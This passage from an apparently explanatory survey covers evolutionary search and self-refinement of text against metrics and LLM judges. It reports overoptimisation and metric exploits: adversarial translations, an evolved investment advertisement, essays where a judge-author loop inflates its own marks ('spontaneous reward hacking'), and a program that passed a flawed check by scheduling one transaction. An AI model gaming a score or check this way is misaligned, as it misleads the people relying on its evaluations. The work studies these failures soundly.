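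The link between frequent improvements and a high final score is partly true by definition, because the final score is the starting score plus all the improvements. The novelty result doesn't have this problem. But Zhang and colleagues measured success by fitness, and a model that reliably raises the fitness score will presumably raise it just as reliably when the score is wrong.

### Keeping the best text of each kind

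Tournament selection soon fills the population with near-copies of a few texts. An archive prevents this by reserving places for different kinds of text. A well-known method of this type, MAP-Elites, works as follows:

1. The designer chooses features, such as length and tone, and divides their possible values into cells.
2. The program takes a text from a randomly chosen occupied cell and alters it.
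3. It measures the new text's features to find the cell it belongs in.
4. The new text takes the cell if the cell is empty or if it is fitter than the current occupant.

An archive for the four kettle descriptions from the first section might have one cell for texts under 40 words, one for 40 to 60 words and one for longer texts. It would keep A, B and D, so A would no longer lose to B for being six words short. Researchers have also used archives in creative writing, where variety is valuable in itself.

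An archive preserves variety, but it doesn't correct errors in the score. The same fitness function ranks the texts in every cell, so a phrase that raises the score without improving the text can spread to all of them.

### How the selection pressure differs from best-of-n

Selection compounds over the generations. In Jon and Bojar's population, each of the 40 original translations starts with 50 copies, or 2.5% of the total. With tournaments of three and no changes to the texts, the fittest translation would make up 7% of the population after one generation, 50% after three and 99.8% after five. Five rounds of these tournaments are equivalent to a best-of-243 draw from the starting population. Since that population contains only 40 different texts, such a draw would almost always pick the fittest one, and further selection would change almost nothing.

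Crossover and mutation keep supplying new texts, and each generation alters texts that earlier generations have already improved, which makes some changes much easier to reach. Suppose a sentence has 10 words, the list of replacements has 100, and one particular combination of four replacements gives a very high score. That combination is one of 21 billion possible four-word changes. But if each of the four replacements raises the score by itself, the search can find them one at a time, in any order. Random single-word changes would then find all four in about 2,000 attempts on average.

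This shortcut works equally well for improvements and exploits, provided each step raises the score. It doesn't help with a correction that requires two changes at once, such as making both subject and verb plural, if either change alone lowers the score. A language model can make both changes in one rewrite.

The KL formula for best-of-n no longer applies, because the candidates are not independent draws from the generator. Jon and Bojar's program scores up to 600,000 candidates per sentence (2,000 in each of 300 generations), and with that many fresh draws, best-of-n would have a KL divergence of at most 12.3 nats. Evolution can go much further. One of their searches produced the sentence "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier". If the generator gave each of the four strange words a probability of one in a million, the whole sentence would have a probability of at most $10^{-24}$.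 A search that always returned this sentence would have a KL divergence of at least

$$-\log 10^{-24} \approx 55 \text{ nats}$$

and best-of-n, which can make a text at most n times as likely, would need more than $10^{24}$ drafts per sentence to match it.

In most evolutionary searches, nobody knows the KL divergence, because it depends on the whole sequence of selections and alterations. A developer therefore can't use the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n results to predict how many generations are too many, and has to check the texts with a held-out evaluator as the search runs.

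### Optimising one translation metric or several

Jon and Bojar tested the method on 150 sentences, using four metrics as fitness functions. BLEU and ChrF measure overlap with a reference translation, BLEU in word sequences and ChrF in character sequences. COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings, scores a translation using the source sentence and a reference. The fourth metric is a version of COMET that doesn't use a reference.

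In normal use there is no human reference, so the program compared each candidate with the 40 original translations instead. With metric U, candidate h and original translations $y_1$ to $y_{40}$, the fitness is the average

$$\frac{1}{40}\sum_{j=1}^{40} U(h, y_j)$$

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses the candidate with the highest average score against the other candidates, so it favours the translation that agrees most with them. The reference-free metric does not require this average.

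As a baseline, Jon and Bojar reranked the 40 translations by the same scores without altering them. They then checked the results with held-out metrics, including BLEURT and UniTE, which they considered the most trustworthy. In the table, "sum" means COMET plus reference-free COMET plus BLEU, and a translation is new if it wasn't among the original 40. The BLEU column compares the final translations with human references, which the search never used.

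| Method | Reference-free COMET | BLEU | UniTE | BLEURT | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's most probable translation | 0.244 | 30.1 | 0.300 | 0.707 | 0% |
| Reranking by reference-free COMET | 0.384 | 29.5 | 0.327 | 0.714 | 0% |
| Evolution by reference-free COMET | 0.555 | 13.2 | 0.032 | 0.602 | 99% |
| Reranking by the sum | 0.362 | 31.2 | 0.369 | 0.726 | 0% |
| Evolution by the sum | 0.420 | 29.5 | 0.395 | 0.717 | 70% |

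Reranking by reference-free COMET slightly lowered BLEU and two other metrics but raised UniTE and BLEURT. When evolution used the same score, the score kept rising while every other metric in the table fell far below its starting point. The score was usable for choosing among 40 ordinary translations, but it failed on the unusual ones that evolution produced. Judging by the other metrics, this is overoptimisation.

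The sum did much better. Compared with the generator's own choice, evolution raised the UniTE score for 62% of the sentences and lowered it for 35%. But reranking alone could achieve most of that gain. Compared with reranking by the same sum, evolution raised the score for 43% of the sentences (about 65) and lowered it for 35% (about 52), a difference that could easily be chance.

UniTE and a newer version of COMET gave higher average scores to the evolved translations, and both differences are statistically significant. BLEURT and a smaller version of COMET gave higher scores to the reranked translations. Whether evolution improved on reranking therefore depends on which metric one trusts, and Jon and Bojar report no human ratings that could settle the question.

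Adding the three scores without rescaling them was also a somewhat arbitrary choice, since each score's effective weight then depended on its scale. The combination may still have worked because its parts have different biases, which may partly cancel out. *Thesis proposal* (Jon, 2024) states that MBR decoding disadvantages rare words because few of the other candidates contain them. Reference-free COMET, however, gave high scores to very unusual words.

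### What each metric failed to penalise

Evolution with COMET as the only score changed about half of the translations. Compared with reranking, it raised COMET from 0.585 to 0.625, while UniTE fell slightly from 0.341 to 0.337, so the extra optimisation didn't help but did little harm.

When the search optimized BLEU, at most 9% of the final translations were new. Jon and Bojar explain that overlap metrics favour the candidate most like the others, so there is little pressure to change it. This explanation fits BLEU but not ChrF. When the search optimized ChrF and could use any token from the original translations, it produced new text for 73% of the sentences, and the UniTE score fell to 0.02. Jon and Bojar's version of ChrF gives more weight to covering the reference than to avoiding extra text, so the search probably raised its score by adding fragments from many different translations.

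Jon and Bojar also ran searches in which the fitness function used the human reference. When they optimized chrF, it rose to 87.1, compared with 65.4 for the best of the 40 candidates, but UniTE fell below zero. A text can share most of a perfect reference's character sequences and still be badly written. When they optimized COMET, UniTE rose from 0.477 to 0.588, higher than reranking with COMET had achieved. Some of the trouble with COMET in the earlier test may therefore have come from using machine translations as references.

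To look for flaws on purpose, they let mutation use any word from an English word list. They counted a result as adversarial if it had a higher fitness than the best original translation but a lower UniTE score. Reference-free COMET produced such a result for 142 of the 150 sentences, BLEU for 113 and ordinary COMET for 57. The threshold was only 0.001 on each metric, so these counts include some trivial differences. But many of the published examples are clearly bad:

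| Fitness function | Before | After | Fitness | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-free COMET | "Model was killed by chef." | "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier" | 0.28 → 0.64 | 0.70 → −1.22 |
| Reference-free COMET | "It is intimate." | "Npaktos intimate" | 0.64 → 0.81 | 1.05 → −0.17 |
| COMET | "a bike tour of Moray" | "a bike tour in Christiania" | 0.83 → 0.95 | 0.58 → 0.07 |
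| BLEU | "It does not meet with a negative or dismissive attitude." | "… furzetop or negative attitude. glaumrie fetalization" | 11.7 → 28.5 | −0.38 → −1.34 |

Reference-free COMET rewarded added adjectives, rare words and invented names, and its winning texts usually had no punctuation. Ordinary COMET had similar but milder faults, and sometimes rewarded doubled punctuation. The bike tour was in Moravia, so the translation was already wrong, but the new error raised the score. BLEU penalises translations shorter than the reference, which may explain the meaningless words at the end of its example.

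Jon and Bojar published all the examples so that developers can use them to train more robust metrics. Random search doesn't start from a list of known errors, so it can find faults that nobody would have thought to test for.

They also tried to evolve an advertisement that reference-free COMET would score above the real translation. For each of 150 Czech sentences, they started from 40 paraphrases of a message urging readers to send money to an investment company. The evolved advertisement outscored the real translation for 13 sentences. In one case, the translation "He's intimate" scored −0.07 and an advertisement for "top premier investment funds" scored 0.40. The attack failed for the other 137 sentences, so the metric does respond to meaning. But a translation company that uses it to decide which texts need human review could miss an advertisement like this one.

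Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, found the opposite fault. They damaged translations automatically and asked people to rate them, and the metrics, which included BLEURT and a version of COMET, tended to penalise the damage too heavily. One of their methods was also a genetic algorithm. The results probably differ because Huang and Baldwin searched for changes that lowered the score by more than one standard deviation, while Jon and Bojar searched for changes that raised it. A metric can penalise some damage too heavily and miss other damage entirely, and a search for higher scores exploits only the damage the metric misses.

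### Newer metrics and human ratings

Jon, Popel and Bojar (2023), in *CUNI at WMT23 General Translation Task*, repeated the test with newer versions of COMET and its reference-free counterpart. Their results for 150 sentences, with both metrics weighted equally, were:

| Fitness function | BLEU | BLEURT | UniTE | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (generator's choice) | 30.1 | 0.707 | 0.301 | 0% |
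| Both COMET metrics, 2020 versions | 25.1 | 0.705 | 0.372 | 86% |
| Both COMET metrics, 2022 versions | 31.7 | 0.731 | 0.406 | 57% |

Searching with the 2022 versions raised scores on all three other metrics, even without BLEU in the fitness function. Jon and colleagues suggest that the newer versions are better at detecting invented content and out-of-place words. The search also changed fewer translations, as expected if the new metrics offer fewer easy ways to gain points. On a second set of 150 sentences, the newer pair again did better than the older one by BLEU, BLEURT and UniTE, though BLEU fell slightly below its starting value.

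Jon and colleagues then entered the method in an international translation competition, using a fitness function that combined the newer COMET pair with BLEU and ChrF. From English to Czech, evolution raised COMET from 88.3, the higher score of the two systems that supplied its candidates, to 90.8. BLEU rose from 42.5 to 43.3 and ChrF from 65.1 to 65.9. From Czech to Ukrainian, COMET rose from 88.0 to 90.9, but BLEU fell from 30.2 to 29.5. The system ranked first by COMET in Ukrainian, just ahead of GPT-4, but trailed it by more than three points on both BLEU and ChrF.

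The fitness function included all three of these metrics or close relatives of them, so none is a held-out evaluator. Only 21.7% of the Czech translations and 35.1% of the Ukrainian ones were new, so much of the improvement probably came from choosing well among existing translations. Jon and colleagues entered the competition mainly to find out whether people would notice an improvement, but their paper reports only automatic scores.

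Different neural metrics may share the same errors. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compared automatic scores with human ratings of translations selected by neural metrics. The metric used for selection overestimated the translations' quality, as expected, but so did other neural metrics. Selecting by several metrics together produced translations that human raters rated higher.

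UniTE and BLEURT are also neural metrics and may share errors with the metric being optimized, so the gains in Jon and Bojar's experiments may look larger than they are. The failures are stronger evidence, because shared errors would tend to hide a fall in quality, yet UniTE scores still fell steeply. Newer metrics have made gross failures less common, but a higher score on another neural metric still can't replace human ratings.

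### An LLM judge as the fitness function

Most kinds of writing have no metric comparable to COMET, so a program has to use a language model as a judge. Zhao and colleagues designed MADE for such cases. One model splits the user's request into requirements that a judge can check separately. For a chart, these might include "Is the chart a scatter plot?" and "Does the title exist?" A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, writes four candidates. A stronger one, GPT-4o, marks each requirement as met or not met and explains what is wrong. A candidate's fitness is the share of requirements it meets. In each of up to three rounds, the program copies the best candidates unchanged and has the small model rewrite the top half, the parents, using the judge's comments.

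The paper reports that its program met 61.9% of requirements in software development, compared with 39.9% for the best rival. It also reports that the share of answers satisfying every constraint rose from 72% to 95% on a set of difficult writing instructions.

The first comparison overstates evolution's effect because the 39.9% is the score of a different system, GPT-Pilot. MADE's first generation met 48.5% of the requirements, so evolution added 13.4 of the 22 points. The share of software tasks that MADE solved completely fell from 3.64% to 1.82%. These percentages correspond to two tasks and one task out of 55, so the fall could be chance, but there is no sign that meeting more requirements led to more finished programs.

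The 72% is a fairer baseline because it comes from single answers by the same small model. The evolved answers averaged 1,987 characters and the single answers 2,025, so padding doesn't explain the gain.

However, the final evaluation doesn't appear to have been independent of the judge that guided the search. That judge also gave the final scores on two of the four benchmarks, one on reasoning and related skills and one on charts. Zhao and colleagues describe no separate evaluator for the software tasks and the writing instructions, and they report no human check on any of the four. If the same judge gave the final scores, they could rise to 95% either because the answers became correct or because their remaining errors became harder for GPT-4o to detect. The program stops revising when the judge finds nothing wrong, so faults that the judge can't detect remain in the answers.

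Zhao and colleagues tested whether the judge was consistent. Its repeated scores agreed closely when they turned up the randomness of its output (0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement). Consistency reduces the number of lucky passes, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge that overlooks the same mistake every time is also consistent.

MADE therefore gives good evidence that language models can revise a text until it meets more of a judge's requirements. It is still unknown whether readers would see as much improvement. A person, or another company's judge that had not guided the search, could test this by marking a sample of the final answers against the original instructions.

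### Comparing methods at equal budgets

Even with an independent evaluator, a higher score would not show that evolution is worth using, because evolution generally tries more texts than the method it is compared with. On the difficult writing instructions, MADE cost 4.7 times as much per prompt as a single answer. The same money would have paid for four or five single answers, from which the judge could have picked the best. If every answer had an independent 72% chance of passing, at least one of five would pass 99.8% of the time. Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but a pass rate of 95% doesn't show that evolution beats best-of-5. For charts, MADE cost 17 times as much as a single attempt. Zhao and colleagues did not test best-of-n at the same cost.

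The translation experiments have the same problem, because reranking scored 40 candidates per sentence while evolution could score 600,000. With the slowest fitness function, evolution took five days on one graphics card to process the 150 sentences, or about 48 minutes each. Jon and colleagues point out that MBR decoding works well with many varied candidates, whereas they started from short lists. Reranking several thousand samples might have achieved as much in less time.

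Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, studied how the budget affects such comparisons. They tested three evolutionary methods, EvoX, AdaEvolve and OpenEvolve (which keeps an archive), on five tasks. The tasks involved programs and geometry problems, so the numbers don't carry over to prose. For each method and task, they ran 40 separate searches of 200 steps. A budget of B proposals can pay for k searches of t steps each, as long as

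$$k \times t \le B$$

They then calculated, from the same records, how good the best result would be on average for each way of dividing the budget. If $M_{(1)}$ to $M_{(40)}$ are the best scores of the 40 searches after t steps, from lowest to highest, the expected best score among k of them is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{40} M_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{40}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that search i has the highest score among k randomly selected searches. This gives an exact average without new runs.

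The best way to divide the budget between the number of searches and their length varied widely. On one scheduling task, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 searches of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 searches of 22 steps. On a task about the cost of data transfers, EvoX ranked last of the three methods when each had one search and first when each had 40. A paper that reports a single run of each method could therefore rank the wrong method first.

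Running more searches also exposed a flaw in one of the scores. Programs for another task had to schedule 100 database transactions in as little time as possible. The validity check confirmed that the scheduled transactions were valid and not repeated, but not that all 100 were included. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 searches exploited this. The highest-scoring program scheduled only one transaction and scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result.

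A single search has a 5% chance of being one of those two. With three searches, the chance that at least one exploits the flaw is 15%, and with ten it is 44%. The exploits also affect AdaEvolve's average for a single search, which at 4,766 was the highest of the three methods. If both exploits scored about the same, the other 38 searches averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

A fair comparison of best-of-n and evolution on text would give both the same budget, counting every draft, comment and call to the judge. It would repeat each search several times, because a single good result could be luck. It would also have people rate the final texts at several budgets, since a larger budget makes a search more likely to produce text that exploits a flaw in the score.

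## Stories, essays and recipes improved against model judges

When a program revises stories or essays to raise a language model's scores, the most convincing check is to have people read the revised texts. A few studies have done this, with mixed results.

### Evolving stories about a spy and a politician

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes QDAIF, a program that evolved opinion pieces about eating vegetables and short stories about a spy and a politician. It keeps the highest-scoring text of each kind in an archive of 20 cells, ranging, for example, from romance to horror. At each step, a language model reads a few texts from the archive and writes another like them. A second model then answers a yes-or-no question about whether the new text is good or on topic. The text's score, from 0 to 1, rises with the probability that the second model assigns to "yes" relative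 to "no".

The researchers compared QDAIF with simpler methods that also produced 2,000 texts per run. For each of three tasks, six people, all co-authors or colleagues, rated each method's fittest text from five cells of the archive. They gave scores from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced each text.

| Method | Texts in the prompt | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples | The same three hand-picked texts every time | 4.13 |
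| QDAIF | Texts from the archive | 3.90 |
| Evolution for quality only | Texts from the 100 fittest so far | 3.53 |
| Random search | Any earlier texts | 3.30 |

The fixed-example method amounts to best-of-n with one winner per kind of text, since it has no evolution and the raters saw only its fittest text in each cell. It did at least as well as evolution with the same number of texts. The gap between the top two methods could easily be chance, because each method had 15 texts and the two raters differed by 0.9 points on average. Still, the ratings show no sign that 2,000 steps of evolution gave readers better texts than 2,000 draws from a good prompt.

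The paper's main measure is the sum of the best fitness in every cell, which rewards variety as well as quality. QDAIF clearly scored highest on it. When the researchers recomputed the measure from human ratings, QDAIF scored 0.772 and fixed examples scored 0.767.

Fitness correlated with human ratings over most of its range, but not among texts with a fitness between 0.995 and 1. A 2,000-step search spends much of its time in this range, for example replacing a text at 0.996 with one at 0.999 even though readers would see no improvement. The researchers suspect that some of these texts contained phrases that raised the model's confidence without improving the story.

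When the search began with texts that the model wrote on request instead of hand-picked examples, the automatic score was about the same, but the average human rating fell from 3.90 to 2.23. A slower form of alteration, which replaces one example in the prompt at a time, narrowed the gap, with ratings of 2.80 for the model-written start and 3.80 for the hand-picked one. Presumably the hand-picked examples keep the search close to ordinary prose, while a search that starts from odd texts puts them into its next prompts and produces more of them.

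The automatic score also didn't reflect the improvement from using larger models to write the stories. Human ratings rose from 3.43 to 3.60 to 4.03 for models with 13, 30 and 70 billion parameters, but the automatic score was lowest for the largest model.

The search produced much worse texts when the researchers replaced the yes-or-no question with a cruder fitness function, which measured how similar a text was to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The highest-scoring texts closely resembled that phrase, and readers rated them 1.7 on average, compared with 3.2 for texts from the same search with the yes-or-no question. Each average comes from only five texts.

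In a final experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems, sorted them by form and tone, and marked them out of 10. The archive's marks totalled 130, against 76 for 200 separate poems. The total is taken across 25 combinations of form and tone, so filling an empty combination raises it even if no poem gets better. The human study covered only the stories and opinion pieces, so only GPT-4 marked the poems.

### Essays that one model both marked and rewrote

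In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied a simpler loop with no population or selection. A judge scores an essay and suggests changes, an author rewrites it, and the new version replaces the old one whether or not it is better. The same language model is used as both judge and author, with different instructions for each role.

The researchers started from 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. Their rubric had four items: conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. The judge scored each item and the essay overall from 1 to 10, and the author model rewrote the essay five times. The researchers ran the loop with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

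For the independent check, they hired 23 people who taught a humanities subject or had a degree in one. Three of them marked each version with the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay. A fresh copy of the model also marked each version separately, without seeing the earlier rounds.

With GPT-3.5, people and the judge gave the original essays similar marks. Over the rewrites, the judge's marks rose far above the human ones and stayed high, while the human marks fell in the last round. A fresh copy of the judge, using the same model and rubric, gave marks that stayed close to the human ones, so a fixed bias toward bad essays can't explain the inflation. Marks were inflated only when the judge could see earlier versions and its own earlier advice.

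The researchers therefore varied how many earlier rounds the judge and the author could each see. The gap between the judge's scores and people's scores appeared when both saw the same number of rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the judge and the author to misread the rubric in the same way. This is plausible, but a judge that sees three rounds while the author sees one still has its own advice in view, so it is unclear why the gap would not persist there. There may also have been a gap in the mismatched settings that was too small to detect with 23 essays in each.

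Conventions was the only item on which human marks kept rising along with the judge's. On the others, human marks levelled off after the first rewrite or fell towards the end. A model can correct punctuation using only the essay, but to add real depth or detail it would need information about what happened that the essay doesn't contain.

One of the published examples shows what the author does instead. A student describes leading a choral speaking team whose members didn't turn up for practice, and ends with a joke about reaching the top three in the district. GPT-3.5's marks went as follows:

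| Version | Style | Depth | Details | Originality | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's essay | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| First rewrite | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Second rewrite | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Third rewrite | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The first rewrite replaced "I felt a shadow enveloping me" with a statement that "an overwhelming sense of disappointment lingered". The judge's feedback was to add deeper reflection. The second rewrite made the opening paragraph more dramatic and added two sentences after the joke, about building trust and "fostering an environment of motivation and collaboration". Everything in between stayed the same, but the depth score rose by two points. The added sentences follow the judge's feedback but spoil the student's ending.

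The judge scored the third rewrite two points lower for details than the second, although the two texts are identical. Some of the variation in its scores therefore doesn't come from the text.

GPT-4 did better. Its marks were also higher than the human ones, but the human marks rose in the later rounds instead of falling.

A loop like this can at least reject a bad rewrite. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) compared repeated refinement alone with refinement that continued only if a judge preferred the new answer. With refinement alone, the fifth answer could be worse than the second. When the judge was added, later answers almost always beat earlier ones in pairwise comparisons, and the full method won up to 72.5% of comparisons against refinement alone. But this only helps if the judge prefers the right version. If the GPT-3.5 judge with its full history had made that decision, it would probably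 have accepted the student's new ending.

### Tests with newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the essay experiment with current models. The closest recent evidence concerns patents. In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write patent applications and revise them four times. A separate judge scored each draft from 1 to 10 on five qualities, and the researchers averaged five sets of scores per draft. The writer received the judge's report in one condition and only a request to improve the draft in the other.

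| Reasoning setting | First draft | After four general revisions | After four revisions with the judge's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extra-High | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

Most of the gain in the Instant setting, 0.90 of 1.28 points, came without the judge's advice. In the Extra-High setting, the advice accounted for about half of the gain. The same judge gave the advice and the scores, so some of the extra gain may come from the writer learning what this judge scores highly.

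A patent attorney marked 22 drafts with the same criteria. The judge's overall marks were 1.85 points higher on average but correlated well with the attorney's (0.72). Most of that agreement came from two qualities:

| Quality | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's mark minus the attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Technical disclosure | 0.62 | +3.41 |
| Readiness for filing | 0.21 | +1.57 |
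| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Resilience in examination | 0.04 | +1.58 |

The claims define what a patent protects, so a judge that can't rank them is unreliable on the most important part. With 22 drafts, though, a measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value as high as 0.5. The results for the claims also show that a judge can give the right average mark and still be nearly useless for choosing between drafts.

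The paper uses the attorney's marks to check the judge and doesn't report whether those marks rose over the four revisions. Koike-Akino and colleagues caution against reading a higher mark from the judge as a professional improvement. The study therefore shows that a recent model can still raise a judge's marks round after round, but not whether the documents got better.

### A judge that preferred slop

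*On Slop*, a 2026 Substack essay, reports much smaller experiments by a blogger who writes with Anthropic's Claude and whose readers had complained about the style of some posts. The essay distinguishes two things people call slop: bad thinking, which is older than language models, and a recognisable machine style. The experiments mostly concern style.

The test case was a paragraph that argues someone as successful in several fields as Arnold Schwarzenegger should be rarer than one in eight billion. The author reduced it to four bullet points, had a model write five new versions from them, and had a model grader pick the best (best-of-5 with an LLM judge).

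The author thought the winner was worse than the original. The winner opens with "Here's the puzzle", calls the product rule "brutal" and ends with "And yet there he is". It is also about 70% longer, at roughly 175 words.

The winning paragraph is also less accurate about statistics than the original. The original claims that a correlation is weaker among extreme cases than overall. The winner claims that knowing someone is the best at one thing tells you "almost nothing" about how good they are at the other. But in the usual model of two normally distributed traits with a correlation of 0.5, someone four standard deviations above average in one is on average two above in the other, so knowing the first tells you a lot about the second. The grader may have missed the error, or it may have detected it and favored the paragraph anyway.

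To see whether this was a fluke, the author ranked human paragraphs and model rewrites without knowing which was which. The author preferred the human text in 90% of cases, and the judge preferred it in 5%. The author guesses that the judge learned to write in the same style as the rewrites and so takes it for good writing. The essay also warns that choosing the judge's least favourite wouldn't solve the problem, because the lowest marks may well go to paragraphs that are broken in some other way.

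Not all judges share this preference. Li and colleagues had several models score human and machine writing against rubrics refined using expert human texts. The weakest judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored machine-written stories and Wikipedia-style text above the human versions, while the stronger judges scored the human versions higher. The 5% figure comes from one grader with one prompt, and a better rubric might have raised it. But *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found a related bias in revised answers. Feedback led to more substantive changes, such as corrected facts, but a pairwise judge still tended to prefer stylistic changes.

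### A word list and a panel of critics

The blogger then built a second system with two scores. A rule-based detector counts signs of machine style from a fixed list. A panel of critics, all language models, looks for faults in the thinking, and each critic reports on one kind of fault only. The loop has three rules:

1. When a critic flags a sentence, the writer gets a detailed explanation and rewrites that sentence.
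2. If the rewrite raises the detector's count, the program rejects it and the writer tries again.
3. The critics narrow their focus as the draft improves.

The detector therefore screens every edit and rejects any written in the usual machine style, even if it answers a critic's objection or makes the argument clearer.

After six rounds, the detector's count was usually close to zero. Some of the critics' objections almost always remained, but few were serious. The new Schwarzenegger paragraph begins "Being elite in any one domain is rare" and explains the product rule before applying it. The author calls it a bit flat. The paragraph also adds real estate to Schwarzenegger's fields of success, which makes the combination look even rarer, but real estate was in neither the original paragraph nor the bullet points.

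The author then ran a blind test on 40 paragraphs not used to build the system, comparing its output with a single rewrite by a leading model and with the human original. The system's paragraphs clearly beat the single rewrites and did about as well as the human originals.

This is a large drop from a 90% preference for human text. But a result near 50% on 40 paragraphs has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the reader could still prefer the human version 65% of the time. The only rater was the author, who had built the system, chosen the list of signs and written the critics' instructions. The author also thought they recognised some of the human paragraphs, and was sometimes wrong. Another reader might care less about machine style and more about how flat the text is.

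The system also did little optimization, making small edits to one paragraph for about six rounds, and the author admits that a program could game the detector with more optimization. The essay doesn't test the detector and the critics separately, so it is unclear which of them produced the results. The experiments cost about $300 in one month, partly because each critic needs a strong model and a lot of computation to find most of the faults.

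### Recipes: more rounds or a different scorer

Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Recipes for Creativity*, tested whether more rounds help. They adapted FunSearch, an evolutionary method that Google DeepMind developed for mathematical problems, to write recipes for the Pillsbury Bake-Off, an American cooking contest. The program keeps several separate groups of recipes. It shows the generator high-scoring recipes from one group, asks for a new recipe, and adds that recipe to the group if it scores well enough. A language model scores each recipe and its accompanying story using the contest's rules.

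Four language models judged the final recipe from each run by different criteria, adapted from a well-known test of creativity. They scored the richness of its ideas, the variety of its ideas, its originality and its detail, each from 1 to 5.

| Recipes | Final creativity score |
|---|---|
| After 5 rounds | 3.92 |
| After 15 rounds | 3.84 |
| After 30 rounds | 3.93 |
| 30 human entries, including the winner | 3.64 |

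Running six rounds of search instead of one raised the score used inside the loop from 4.00 to 4.71, but the creativity score stayed at about 4.1. The contest's rules, which the search was optimising for, don't measure creativity. This outcome is milder than overoptimisation because creativity did not fall.

The choice of scorer had a larger effect. When a smaller model did the scoring inside the loop, the final recipes got higher marks for overall creativity and for everything else except originality. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a larger model may give higher scores to well-formed but conservative recipes. The larger model was also one of the four final judges, which should have helped the recipes it had selected, so this overlap can't explain why they did worse. But the overlap makes every absolute score in the study harder to trust.

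No person rated the generated recipes, so it is unknown whether people would agree. One recipe that survived 30 rounds puts crescent rolls under a tomato and yuzu sauce, crispy prosciutto, and whipped cream with matcha and parmesan. A language model can tell from the ingredient list that this is unusual, but the contest also depends on whether anybody wants to eat it. The generated recipes' lead over the human entries is therefore weak evidence, especially since model judges often favour machine-written text. The real winner of the contest scored near the top of the human entries but not first, and it scored higher for originality than the generated recipes.

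### Building a story premise one part at a time

A story premise is a sentence or so that sums up a plot. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *StorySpark*, evolve one in five parts: background, main character, event, ending and twist. For each part in turn, the program does the following:

1. A language model proposes several candidates that fit the parts already chosen.
2. The model writes each candidate into a temporary premise, so that the judge reads it in context.
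3. The judge gives marks from 0 to 100 for fascination, completeness and originality, with a short explanation of each.
4. The model revises single candidates or combines pairs of them, using the judge's explanations.
5. The program carries the best candidates forward to the next part.

Within a branch, the program ranks candidates without adding up their three marks. A candidate ranks lower if another is at least as good on all three marks and better on at least one. A strange but incomplete idea can therefore survive next to a complete but familiar one, and a later part may supply what the strange idea lacks. The program also reserves places for each line of development, so one strong line can't fill the whole set.

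DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the premises, judged them during the search and gave the main final scores. It judged 1,000 premises from each method. CPX uses a single prompt with a few example premises, and MoPS combines parts from a fixed collection without evolving them.

| Method | Fascination | Completeness | Originality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StorySpark | 87.8 | 87.5 | 83.4 | 86.2 |
| CPX | 87.7 | 88.3 | 79.0 | 85.0 |
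| MoPS | 87.1 | 87.8 | 77.8 | 84.2 |

StorySpark's 1.2-point lead over CPX comes entirely from originality, and it took a lot of extra work. With the published settings, StorySpark judges about 1,600 partial premises per genre to produce 288 final ones, or more than five for each. CPX's overall scores have a standard deviation of 1.9. If they are normally distributed, and vary as much within a genre as across all of them, keeping the best of three CPX premises would give an average of about 86.6. So a small best-of-n might have scored as well with this judge as the evolutionary search did. Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

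OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which took no part in the search, scored the same premises and also put StorySpark first, with a similar lead overall and a larger one in originality. In pairwise comparisons, DeepSeek ranked StorySpark first and GPT-5.2 ranked it second, behind CPX. These comparisons are noisy. In 42% of DeepSeek's 5,600 comparisons, the verdict changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two premises, and they counted those as ties.

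Four students then rated 20 premises per method from 1 to 5 without knowing the source of each one. Two of the sources were collections of human writing, one of writing prompt titles from Reddit and the other of game descriptions from the storytelling site Storium.

| Students' rating | StorySpark | MoPS | Reddit prompts | Storium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.30 | 3.20 | 2.38 | 2.19 |
| Originality | 3.12 | 2.66 | 2.29 | 1.88 |
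| Fascination | 2.70 | 2.90 | 2.81 | 2.15 |
| Completeness | 4.08 | 4.04 | 2.04 | 2.54 |

The students agreed with the model judge that StorySpark's premises were more original. They found StorySpark's premises less fascinating than those from MoPS or Reddit, although the judge had ranked StorySpark first for fascination too. With only 20 premises per method and no published margin of error, the overall lead of 0.10 is weak evidence of a real difference. The human test left out CPX, the strongest rival by the automatic scores.

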